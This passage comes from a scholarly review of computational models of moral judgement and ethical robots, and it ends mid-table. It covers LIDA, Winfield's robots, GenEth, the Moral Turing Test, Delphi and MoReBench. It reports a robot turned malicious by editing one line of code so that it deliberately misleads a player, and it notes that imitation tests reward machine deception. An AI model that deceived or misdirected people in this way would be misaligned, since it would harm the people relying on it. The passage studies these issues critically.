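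By that measure the rival did better, but it had nine adjustable parameters to fit 17 clips, while the effort model had three. When Sosa and colleagues estimated how well each would predict ratings it had not been fitted to, the two performed almost equally well. In a third experiment, with over 200 people, the effort model predicted judgements of responsibility clearly better than the visual features did.

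The second experiment gives two other reasons for caution. A single yes-or-no feature, whether the blue figure moved at all, correlated with the moral ratings at 0.92. The effort scores behind the 0.91 correlation came from other participants who had watched the clips, and the effort scores from the physics simulation correlated with the moral ratings at only 0.72. The 0.91 correlation therefore relied on human judgement for part of the process that the model was supposed to explain.

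The model also assumes a fixed connection between what someone wanted and how badly others judge them, but *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews evidence that the weight people give to intentions varies with the culture, the kind of wrong and the relationship between those involved. The movements on the screen also do not show whether the blue figure has broken a promise.

### From verdicts to choices

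People's verdicts on stories may not match what they do when something is at stake. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe experiments in which participants could earn extra money by accepting extra electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. The model gives the more harmful option a value of

*V* = (1 − *κ*)*m* − *κs*,

where *m* is the extra money, *s* the number of extra shocks, and *κ* how much the person dislikes causing them. With 10 units of money, 5 shocks and *κ* at 0.6, the value is 4 − 3 = 1, so the person will probably accept. With *κ* at 0.7, it is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, and she will probably refuse.

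The best of the models the experimenters compared had separate values of *κ* for shocks to oneself and shocks to others. On average, people needed more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Their values of *κ* also affected how much weight they gave to pain and profit when they blamed others for similar choices. Using *κ* from one task to predict judgements in another is a harder test of the model than predicting more answers in the same task.

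Even so, *κ* is only an exchange rate between money and pain. A high value might mean that someone cares more about another person's pain, or that she values money less when she earns it by hurting people. Either mechanism can lead to the same choices. Brain scans supported the second. In people who were more reluctant to shock others than themselves, a region involved in valuing rewards responded less to money earned from a stranger's pain. No region showed a matching difference in its response to pain.

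### Correlation and agreement

Suppose people rate five actions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on average, where 1 is "completely wrong" and 5 is "completely fine". A model rates the same actions 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The correlation is 1 because the model's ratings rise linearly with the human ratings. Yet the model's ratings are too high by 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, or 1 point on average, and it gives a 3 to an action people consider completely wrong. Lin's concordance coefficient, which reaches 1 only if the ratings are identical, is about 0.6.

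How much this mismatch matters depends on what the model is for. Doubling the model's ratings and subtracting 5 gives the human ratings exactly, so the model has captured the pattern of people's judgements even though its ratings differ from theirs. Psychologists routinely make such adjustments when they fit a model. But a program must match the ratings themselves if it will replace human participants or act whenever a rating exceeds 3.

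Correlations also depend on the choice of cases. If the list runs from murder to helping a neighbour, a model can achieve a high correlation by telling terrible acts from kind ones, even if it is useless at the difficult cases in between. A psychologist interested in the difficult cases should report the correlation for them separately.

### Language models as models of people

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared ratings from GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, with average human ratings of 464 moral scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95. The result became prominent in a debate about whether language models could replace some human participants. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues replied in 2025 that ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgements, despite high correlations. They argued that researchers should also measure how far apart the ratings are.

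Closer agreement would make a language model more useful for predicting opinion, for example when a psychologist is choosing scenarios to test on people. The model would still have to match the spread of human answers as well as their average. In the fishing hook experiment, a model that always gave the average verdict would not reflect that most participants never changed their minds.

However, a model can predict people's moral judgements without explaining how they make them. Mikhail and Levine propose particular steps by which people reach a judgement, so a critic can change one detail of a case and see whether people respond as those steps require. Language model developers have not proposed any such steps. A language model also learns from text in which people recorded their moral opinions, so its ratings could match theirs whether or not it reaches them in the same way. In Craver's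 terms, a good match gives at most a how-possibly model, and nobody has yet described how that model works.

Psychologists can test whether a language model responds to changes in a dilemma as people do. Experiments have found that people rely less on simple rules and more on effortful reasoning as the stakes rise. The evidence that language models do the same is mixed. If a model gave human-like ratings but did not make this shift, that would be evidence against its having reached those ratings as people do.

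## What moral architectures and ethical robots have demonstrated

Mikhail's and Levine's models start from a case that somebody has already described and stop once they return a verdict. But the woman on the pavement has to do everything from spotting a man on the ground to kneeling beside him. A *moral architecture* is a design that specifies which components produce a moral decision and how they interact. An unusually detailed example is LIDA, which Wallach, Franklin and Allen hoped to use to build a moral agent. The systems that researchers have run on moral problems are much simpler.

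### One cycle of LIDA

LIDA grew out of IDA, a working program that found new postings for US sailors finishing a tour of duty. LIDA follows *global workspace theory*, the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars's 1988 account of how unconscious processes compete for attention and the mind broadcasts the winner's information.

LIDA repeats this competition in cycles. Wallach and colleagues estimate that each cycle takes about 300 milliseconds in people, and that five to ten occur every second because they overlap. Suppose a LIDA robot comes across the fallen man. Its sensors pick up shapes and sounds, and its perceptual memory turns them into categories such as "man" and "lying down". These categories bring back memories of similar events. Small programs called codelets then combine the perceptions and memories into a model of the situation in a temporary store called the workspace.

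LIDA's model may contain too much to consider at once, so attention codelets each enter part of it in a competition. LIDA broadcasts the winning part, which activates templates in procedural memory. Each template pairs an action with a suitable context and an expected result. LIDA selects a template, carries out its action and starts again.

All of LIDA's motivation comes from feelings, which are items in its perceptual memory with a positive or negative value. If the robot associates groans with distress, the distress helps its perception of a groaning man win the competition for attention, and then strengthens the templates for responding to distress. Wallach and colleagues leave open whether a number representing distress would have the full effect of the feeling.

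### Copying the office software

LIDA makes most choices, including most moral ones, in a single cycle, and only new situations need deliberation over many cycles. Wallach and colleagues adapted this deliberation process from William James's 1890 theory of the will. Attention codelets called *proposers* raise possible actions, *objectors* raise reasons against them, and *supporters* raise reasons in favour.

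In one example of how LIDA would work, an employee uses Photoshop, an expensive image-editing program, at work and would like a copy on her home computer. A proposer wins the competition, and the idea of copying the program comes to mind. LIDA writes the proposal into the workspace and creates a *timekeeper*, which starts a timer. Because LIDA associates copying with stealing, the proposal also retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" from memory. An objector uses the rule to form the thought that copying Photoshop would be stealing. When this thought wins the competition, the timer stops and resets.

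A supporter then points out that she would use the program for company projects, and the timer restarts. An objector replies that she would also use it for personal projects. If the timer runs out before another objection arrives, LIDA selects copying, barring an emergency. If strong objections persist, the proposal fades or a proposer suggests a better option, such as asking the company for a second licence. Wallach and colleagues don't say what the employee decides.

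To stop the argument going on for ever, each codelet loses strength whenever it wins attention, and each restart of the timer is shorter than the last. Suppose the timer runs for ten cycles at first, then eight, then six, and the objector always needs seven cycles to win attention again. The objector interrupts the first two countdowns but not the third, so the employee copies the program, even though nothing has checked whether the supporter's argument answers the objection.

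People may well talk themselves into things in this way, so the timekeeper is a reasonable hypothesis about human psychology, but it is a less attractive way to get the right answer. Wallach and colleagues describe LIDA as morally neutral and accept that an agent built on it might follow strong impulses without considering other people.

Repetition can make the rule automatic. If the employee often faces this temptation, LIDA may form a new category, "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", and link it to negative feelings. The category then becomes part of how she perceives the situation and suppresses the proposer, so copying no longer comes to mind. If the licence allows a second copy at home, copying can instead become a habitual, single-cycle action, provided she has deliberately chosen it at least once.

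After each action, another codelet compares the outcome with the prediction, and a discrepancy affects similar choices later. The employee would learn from this if she expected praise and got a reprimand, but not if she stole and got away with it as she expected.

### What was missing, and how to test the rest

LIDA had no theory of mind, and its designers had not worked out how it would learn what to attend to. They had postponed language until the rest of the system was running. They also listed problems that more programming might not solve: building and evaluating complex scenarios might take too much computation, proposers and objectors might be too simple to capture human moral conflict, and the agent might need felt experience. Language models could now supply much of the missing language, but adding one would not show that the rest of LIDA worked.

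Parts of LIDA were running in 2010, but the paper reports no run of the Photoshop case. Wallach and colleagues wrote in it that nobody could tell whether LIDA had enough moral acumen for moral agency without building and testing it. Their 2011 paper on consciousness again uses LIDA to illustrate moral decisions, without reporting a trial of one.

A good test would have been to predict which judgements would fail without a particular component, then remove it. Without objectors, LIDA should copy software in unfamiliar cases but still refuse where the rule has become automatic. Without perceptual learning, it should still refuse after deliberation, but the hundredth refusal should take as long as the first. Without the timekeeper, it should have trouble finishing any deliberation, but its single-cycle choices should be unaffected.

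If these predictions held, they would show that the components do the jobs their names suggest. A program that only looked up verdicts would not fail in this pattern. To support the claim that the architecture explains human moral judgement, researchers would also have to find the pattern in people. For example, if hurrying people shortens their timer, they should give in to weaker excuses.

*A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (Plebe, 2014) came fairly close to such a test with a simulation of several brain areas. The model receives simple scenes as input and learns that fruit tastes good. In the first stage of training, the simulated amygdala, which handles negative emotions, plays no part, and the model ends up taking fruit about 90% of the time. In the second stage, the amygdala is active, and an angry face follows whenever the fruit is in the bottom right quarter of the scene, where it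 belongs to someone else. By the end, the model takes this forbidden fruit less than 1% of the time and other fruit more than 90% of the time.

Plebe introduced the amygdala and the angry face together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the amygdala's effect. Switching off the amygdala in the fully trained model would have been a better test. In the final step, Plebe identified which simulated neurons responded most to each kind of scene, then assigned the decision "eat" to the group for free fruit and "ignore" to the group for forbidden fruit. The network therefore learned to tell the scenes apart, but Plebe supplied the decision to refuse the forbidden fruit. The result is a partial how-possibly model of learning a prohibition. Plebe acknowledges that it covers a single moral situation and omits many relevant brain areas.

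### A robot that keeps others out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built and ran a much simpler architecture. Their robot simulates several possible actions and scores the danger each would pose to itself and to others. They illustrate the method with a robot and a person near a hole, scoring danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
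|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this case, it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person before she reaches the hole.

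In the experiments, a small wheeled robot called A had this ability, and a second robot, H, stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual square 60 cm across that H could not detect. Every half second, a laptop connected to A simulated about thirty possible moves up to ten seconds ahead. Overhead cameras tracked the robots' positions.

When A was alone, it always avoided the hole. When H headed for the hole, A left its own route and moved into H's path, and H's ordinary collision avoidance made H turn away. A rescued H in every run.

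Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, H2, so that two robots approached the hole at once. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in 14 runs. The two robots were in equal danger, so A wavered between them until it was too late. When it did save one, it was because small differences in starting position or timing had led it to detect one robot's danger first.

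Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is a good reason not to let engineers decide whose life matters more. But on almost any ethical view, saving one is better than saving neither, and a coin toss would have been enough to choose between them. LIDA's timekeeper is meant to prevent this kind of wavering.

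The experiment supports the verdict claim for one rescuer, one kind of danger and one potential victim. Robot A also meets the modest definition of an artificial moral agent, since the danger to H affects what it does. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes a sensible description of such a robot as attending to one kind of moral consideration, which doesn't mean it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield did not make the agency claim. He told the electronics magazine Elektor that people can choose whether to behave ethically, whereas his simple robots are hard-wired.

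### Putting people before orders

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) used the same approach in humanoid robots to rank several priorities. These came from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must protect people, obey orders unless this would endanger someone, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either duty.

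A separate *Ethical Layer* checks the actions that the robot's ordinary controller proposes. It simulates where each action would leave the robot and the person, then rates the safety of each as

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the distance in metres from a place marked as dangerous. Safety is about 0.08 at that place and 0.92 half a metre away. If an action would leave the person's safety at 0.75 or lower, the layer rates the action by the person's safety alone. If it is higher, which means that the person is more than about 36 cm from the danger, the layer considers any order the robot has received and the robot's own safety.

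Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments, again with a second robot standing in for the person. Without an order, the first robot avoided a dangerous place, but it went there when ordered to. It also approached danger to block the other robot's path. In the last experiment, it delayed carrying out an order until it had stopped the other robot from reaching the danger. The program was the same in all four experiments, so the changes in the robot's behaviour came from changes in the situation.

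These results show that a fixed ranking of priorities can control a physical robot, at least in an arena with two destinations. The robot's model of a person consists of four assumptions: she walks in a straight line, she is safer further from the danger, she stops within half a metre of the robot, and she likes it to follow her orders. The other robot was programmed to stop at that distance, but a real person might walk round, and then the robot's prediction would be wrong. The robot also could not help the man on the pavement, because it protects people only by keeping them away from a place that somebody has marked as dangerous.

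### Changing one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how small the specifically ethical part of such a design can be. Their robot helps a player, also a robot, choose between two buttons, one of which brings a reward. The helper has the correct answer and predicts where the player is going. It waves its arms and points to the other button if the player is heading for the wrong one, and otherwise does not intervene.

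The researchers then changed the one line of code that scores outcomes. One change made the robot take the reward for itself and sometimes block the player's way. Another, which differed from the helpful version only by a minus sign, made the robot malicious. It directed the player to the wrong button whenever she was about to choose correctly, although it gained nothing by this.

All the versions predict the player's behaviour in the same way, and the malicious one is as responsive to her interests as the helpful one. Showing that a machine understands what people want is therefore not evidence that it will treat them well. The same is true of people, since a confidence trickster also understands what his victims want, but editing one line of code can turn the helpful machine malicious, and a person can't be changed that easily.

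Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into robots such as driverless cars. They acknowledge that hackers can attack any robot, but argue that a short list of explicit rules is an easier target. Encryption or having the robot verify its rules with a secure server might help, but they doubt that either would stop a determined attacker. This is a serious argument against selling such robots, but not against the claim that an unaltered robot gives good verdicts.

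### Learning principles from ethicists

Winfield and his colleagues wrote their robots' priorities themselves. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives principles from cases ethicists have judged.

Suppose a driver keeps drifting out of her lane on a clear road, and the car could take control. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting her autonomy, and leaving her alone scores the reverse. An ethicist says the car should take control. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one, and records +2 for staying in lane and −2 for respecting her autonomy.

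GenEth starts with a principle so permissive that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum score differences the principle requires until the principle no longer yields any choice the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes a choice the ethicist accepted, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover it. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

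From six driving cases, GenEth learned a principle with five alternative clauses. One favours any action that does better at staying in lane, and another favours any action that does better at preventing imminent harm to people. If the driver has swerved out of her lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back towards the child, the first of these clauses favours taking control and the second favours leaving her alone. The principle therefore ranks each option above the other.

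Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything and that more cases would refine the principle. An ethicist could correct this fault by entering the case of the child. But somebody has to think of the case first, which is the difficulty McDowell raised about written rules.

Five ethicists answered 28 questions in an evaluation of GenEth. The questions covered reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and at least three of the five agreed with GenEth on every question. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (85%).

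This supports the verdict claim in four narrow areas, but about 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from. Its principles fit those cases by design, so only about eleven questions tested it on new cases. There is also some support for part of the competence claim, because GenEth's answers depend on features such as harm and autonomy, and it can trace an answer back to the cases behind it. However, people chose the features and scored every case, so GenEth did not have to detect that anyone was in danger.

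In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later used principles of this kind in a simulated robot and a real one. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists really disagree. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues instead respond to disagreement with a design that draws on cases from several ethical frameworks.

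### Learning from what people do

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean also want a machine to learn from examples, but without producing explicit rules. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016), they propose an agent that learns from data about typical human behaviour to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. They recommend *neuroevolution*, in which a program creates many slightly different neural networks, keeps those that perform best and varies them again. Over many rounds, the surviving networks should develop stable dispositions, which Howard and Muntean compare to virtues.

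In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean (2017) apply their model to an example based on Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, where the occupants must decide whether to take more people on board. They see the model as an illustration of particularism, since it learns patterns instead of following principles. Guarini's network had already learned to classify moral cases without being trained on principles, so the more ambitious part of their proposal is an agent that develops moral dispositions.

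The researchers say only that their agent is "supposedly able" to predict behaviour consistent with its training data in a new situation. Even if it succeeded, this would support the verdict claim only where typical behaviour is acceptable. If most passers-by ignored people lying on the pavement, an agent that learned from them might do the same. The evolutionary process would not correct this, because it keeps the networks that best fit the standard the researchers chose.

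### The problem of scale

The rapid growth in combinations of actions that Stenseke described also affects Winfield's robot. Its laptop could simulate thirty ten-second futures every half second, one for each of thirty possible moves. Planning three moves in a row, with thirty options for each, would produce 27,000 plans, and checking them all in the same time would take a computer about 900 times faster. The robot could search more selectively, but it would then face the frame problem again in deciding which plans to ignore.

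Learning from cases has a similar problem. Anderson, Anderson and Armen's earlier system, MedEthEx, dealt with a medical dilemma that had only 18 possible combinations of three duties, and four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. The driving example has five duties. The difference between two options can take five values for two of the duties and nine for the other three, which gives 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 combinations, and GenEth learned from six cases. A simple pattern might still cover them all, but success with 18 combinations is little reason to expect one.

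More computing power and more cases would help with both problems, but they would not be enough for Winfield's robot to distinguish an injured man from a sunbather, because its designers gave it the location of the only danger in its world. If that world also included broken glass, traffic and heart attacks, the robot would need a way to recognise each of them, or a way to learn to do so.

These designs might still scale, and researchers could test this by enlarging the world in steps and recording how performance changes. Winfield and colleagues took one such step by increasing the number of robots in danger from one to two. It was sometimes physically impossible for A to save both, so the fair comparison is how often it saved at least one. It did so in every run with one robot in danger, but in only 19 of 33 runs with two.

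## Comparing a machine's moral answers with people's

Anyone could see, without a theory of ethics, that Winfield's robot had failed when both of the others reached the hole. Most moral questions have no such obvious result. For example, no measurement will settle whether a guest should force himself to eat an awful dinner that a friend cooked to show she cares. Researchers who want to know how well a machine answers such questions therefore often compare it with people. Somebody still has to choose the people, questions and judges, and the result can depend heavily on those choices, even though the comparison seems to test for moral ability without anyone having to agree about morality first.

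### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing compared this with a similar game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often about the machine as about the man.

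Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's imitation game in 2000. In their *Moral Turing Test*, the interrogator asks only about morality, and the machine passes if interrogators can't identify it more often than they would by chance. The test is attractive because people who disagree about what makes an act right might still agree that a machine talks about right and wrong as a person does.

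Allen and colleagues saw that talking well about morality is different from behaving well, so they considered giving the interrogator descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with identifying details removed. But the interrogator might then be able to identify the machine because it behaved better. Suppose a hundred passers-by and a hundred delivery robots each come across an injured stranger, and 60 of the people stop but all of the robots do. An interrogator who reads that someone did not stop will know it was a person. For the robots to be indistinguishable from the people, 40 of them would also have to walk past.

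In the *comparative* Moral Turing Test, an interrogator compares a machine with a person and says whether one is less moral than the other. The machine passes if the interrogator does not judge it less moral than the person. Unlike the original test, this version does not reward a machine for copying human failings, but it loses part of the original's appeal because the interrogator needs her own moral standard to decide who behaved worse. A machine can also do well on average despite a terrible fault. For example, a robot that helped 99 strangers and ran over the hundredth might still do better than people in most comparisons.

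### Imitation, action and verification

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that both original versions of the moral Turing test measure the wrong thing. They argue that judging whether an act is right or wrong is a different ability from doing the right thing, since someone can be good at judging and never help anybody. They extend this objection to the version that uses descriptions of actions, because a description is not an action. That seems too strict, since courts also work from descriptions of what people did, and accurate descriptions are evidence about conduct. The objection is fair against the conversational version, which is closer to the experiments that researchers have run with language models.

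Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that imitation is a bad basis for any moral test of machines, even one built on scenarios about action. It rewards deception, since a machine can pass by hiding what it is. It also lets through inadequate reasoning that happens to sound right, and it can make a machine perform worse than it is able to. Arnold and Scheutz proposed *verification* instead, meaning that engineers should design the machine's reasoning to be transparent and accountable, so that an inspector can use it to predict how the machine will behave.

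An engineer could read the code of Vanderelst and Winfield's helper robot and find the minus sign that made it malicious, whereas a talking version of the same robot might win over an interrogator. However, this kind of verification suits designs whose rules somebody wrote. Nobody can tell from a language model's billions of parameters how it will treat an injured man, so an examiner may learn more by talking to it than by reading its code.

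Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test as a good *sufficiency* test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. On this view, a machine that passes is acting morally, but one that fails might be too, so robots that fail because they act better than people don't count against the test. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot replied later that year in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn answered her in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

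How much a machine could establish by passing such a game depends on how one interprets the game's purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* distinguishes three readings of Turing's original game. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. Véliz and Sparrow reject the corresponding assumption about morality, that acting morally is nothing more than behaving as if one acted morally. If that were true, a thorough enough pass would by definition be sufficient to show that a machine acts morally.

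On the inductive reading, a machine's success in conversation is evidence that it imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. That evidence is weaker now that training on human text can produce such conversation.

Proudfoot has proposed the third reading, on which a machine thinks if people in the game respond to it as a thinking thing. This would be hard to extend to morality. A swindler doesn't become honest when everyone he meets trusts him, and he could pass a conversational test of honesty as well as any honest person. Bohn's sufficiency claim has to account for such cases. The test could be made long enough to include what the swindler does with other people's money, but it would then be much more than a conversation. Antipov (2025) surveys variants of the test and concludes that it can show that a system is ethically safe but not that it is a moral agent.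 The swindler is also a problem for the claim about safety, because he could pass a conversational test and still cheat people.

### What readers preferred

Philosophers had argued about the test for more than twenty years before Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified version in 2024, for *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They used GPT-4, now several generations old, and ten short accounts of bad behaviour from Aharoni's earlier work on psychopathic offenders. Five were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

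A class of 68 philosophy undergraduates explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and trained raters picked the best answers. GPT-4 answered the same questions with a limit of 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

Of the 299 US adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks. They compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one had. For each pair, they chose which answer they agreed with more and which writer seemed more virtuous, intelligent, fair and so on, or said they had no preference.

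The typical participant agreed with GPT-4 in two more pairs than with the student, for example five against three with two ties. GPT-4's lead was three pairs for intelligence, two for rationality and one each for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Participants showed no clear preference on compassion, emotionality or bias. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test by a modest margin that was consistent across participants.

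The participants then learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and tried to identify it. The typical participant was right about seven times out of ten, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the perceived superiority of its answers may have given it away, as Allen and colleagues had feared. But style could explain the result equally well. When asked how the answers differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324.

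The experiment was carefully done, but it takes little moral insight to see that robbing a man at gunpoint is wrong. Participants were mostly comparing the quality of the explanations. The student's answer about the robbery said that the gunman had hurt an innocent man and robbed a hard-working one to feed an addiction. GPT-4's answer mentioned the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, which sounds more like an ethics textbook. Readers unsurprisingly found it more intelligent, but the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 would do better than the student on a hard case.

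In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which a philosopher answers readers' moral questions. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is a harder comparison than the one with undergraduates because the human author was an expert and the questions were real dilemmas.

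But the judges were ordinary readers, so the result concerns *perceived* expertise, as the study's title indicates. Readers who could reliably tell good moral advice from advice that only sounds good would have less need of an ethicist. Similarly, people who rated two tax advisers on how thoughtful their letters seemed might well prefer the one whose figures were wrong.

People also judge an answer by who they think wrote it. In another experiment, 230 people preferred language models' assessments of moral scenarios to human ones, but were less likely to agree with any assessment they thought a machine had written. Aharoni's participants, who had just favoured GPT-4's answers, said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers therefore have to hide the source to get a fair rating, but this also hides who is speaking, which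 Sparrow thinks gives moral advice its weight.

All these ratings give some support to the verdict claim, because a system that gave appalling advice would presumably have been rated lower, but they give little support to the competence claim, because a good imitator would also be rated highly.

### Choosing the yardstick

A test of this kind needs a standard for a good answer, and reasonable people disagree about the hard cases. The simplest standard is what most people think. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. A user typed in an action and got back a short verdict. Human raters accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model without that training.

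Delphi's training clearly taught it a good deal about what people say is wrong, including how a detail can reverse a verdict. But members of the public soon found that an early version would approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. The 92.1% is an average over mostly ordinary cases like those in the training data, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves when a user tries to make it fail. The researchers also trained Delphi on ordinary people's opinions and then had ordinary people mark its answers, so a high score mainly means that it learned those opinions.

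Another odd consequence of using majority opinion as a yardstick is that a machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of a hundred dilemmas. Two people picked at random will agree on an average of 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²). A machine that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly picked person on an average of 60%, even if it only looks up opinion polls. This advantage shrinks towards zero on easy cases, where nearly everyone agrees, so it arises mainly on disputed ones, where matching the majority is weaker evidence of being right.

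A machine's moral judgements can also be compared with those of experts. Four ethicists who had not worked on GenEth marked its principles, and their agreement with it was impressive partly because ethicists mostly agree on the cases used. On cases where ethicists disagree, the result would depend partly on which experts the researcher chose.

Researchers can check a machine's moral answers against stated principles instead of polls or panels. An inspector could check whether a driverless car obeys the German commission's rule against using victims' ages, even if she disagreed with it. A less demanding approach is to give a machine a moral theory and see if it can apply it. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with 150 dilemmas and five theories. Models did best with Kant's theory of duty (66% on average) and Bentham's utilitarianism (65%), which aims at the greatest total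 happiness. They did worse with Aristotle's ethics of character (58%) and David Gauthier's theory (57%), on which morality consists of rules that self-interested people would agree to.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that there may be more academic writing about Kant and utilitarianism for the models to learn from. Whatever the reason, the ability to argue like a utilitarian is not evidence that a model is one, since philosophy students regularly write essays arguing for theories they reject. Nor is it evidence that the model can identify cases where utilitarianism goes wrong.

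The remaining standard is the quality of the reasoning. A teacher can give the same mark to two essays that reach opposite conclusions if both notice what matters and weigh it sensibly. Judging the reasoning is the most promising of the four standards for dilemmas with more than one defensible answer, and Chiu and colleagues built their main test on it.

### Marking the reasoning

MoReBench contains 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, as with the awful dinner. In others, an AI system has to act by itself, for example by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote a *rubric* for each dilemma, a list of what a good answer should contain or avoid. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The rubrics have 23,018 criteria in total, each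 weighted from −3 (a critical fault) to 3 (critically important).

A rubric for the woman on her way to the station might say that a good answer notes that the man may be badly hurt (3), considers how her lateness will affect her brother (2) and suggests calling an ambulance (2). Telling her to walk on without checking on the man would be a fault (−3). An answer that mentions the injury and the ambulance, leaves out the brother and avoids the fault would get 8 of the 10 points (3 + 2 + 3), or 80%.

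To check whether the rubrics favoured one side, experts wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 dilemmas, and other experts wrote equally careful answers arguing for the opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The rubrics therefore showed no noticeable bias, though 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a small one. Experts also wrote deliberately mediocre and poor answers, and the rubrics distinguished these from the good ones.

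Expert answers also fell well short of a perfect score in the same check. The formula in the paper subtracts the points an answer misses, so the answer about the ambulance would get (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. On that scale, the experts' 0.53 means they satisfied about 77% of the weight, but if the scores are plain proportions, they satisfied 53%. Either way, experts writing carefully left out about a quarter or more of what other experts thought a good answer should contain. A model that scores 70% might therefore be slightly worse than an expert or considerably better, depending on which scale the paper used.

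Chiu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to mark the answers because having a person mark every one would have been too expensive. In its worst category, the model's agreement with human experts scored 76 out of 100. Random errors of this size matter little over thousands of criteria, but systematic errors, such as giving credit for a passing mention, would matter more.

The main results concern *thinking traces*, the working that a model generates before its answer. For commercial models, these are usually summaries of the working. Across 14 models, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing them logically. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, a model did not mention that students who relied on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and play worse in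 tournaments as a result. Chiu and colleagues conclude that skill in mathematics and programming does not carry over reliably to moral reasoning.

Part of the advantage on harmful advice may come from how answers are marked. An answer satisfies a negatively weighted criterion by not doing what the criterion describes, so a blank answer would satisfy all such criteria.

The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families. The smallest scored highest in three, and a mid-sized model did in the other two. Scores also had almost no correlation with results on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Chiu and colleagues suspect that smaller models write out steps that larger ones take implicitly, which gives the marker more to credit.

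To allow for this, they also calculated a score that penalises length, multiplying each result by 1,000 and dividing by the average number of characters. A score of 60 for traces of 3,000 characters then becomes 20. With this penalty, the largest model came first in four of the five families. Whether large or small models rank higher for moral reasoning therefore depends on a non-moral judgement about how much to penalise length.

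### When the models write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. The philosophers who wrote its rubrics had to list everything a good answer might mention, but the models had to write an answer. Good answers are selective, so leaving out a consideration doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed it. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task. The models wrote their own rubrics for 100 dilemmas, and the same automatic marker checked how many of the human criteria they had captured.

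| Model | Score of its ordinary answers (%) | Human criteria captured by its rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
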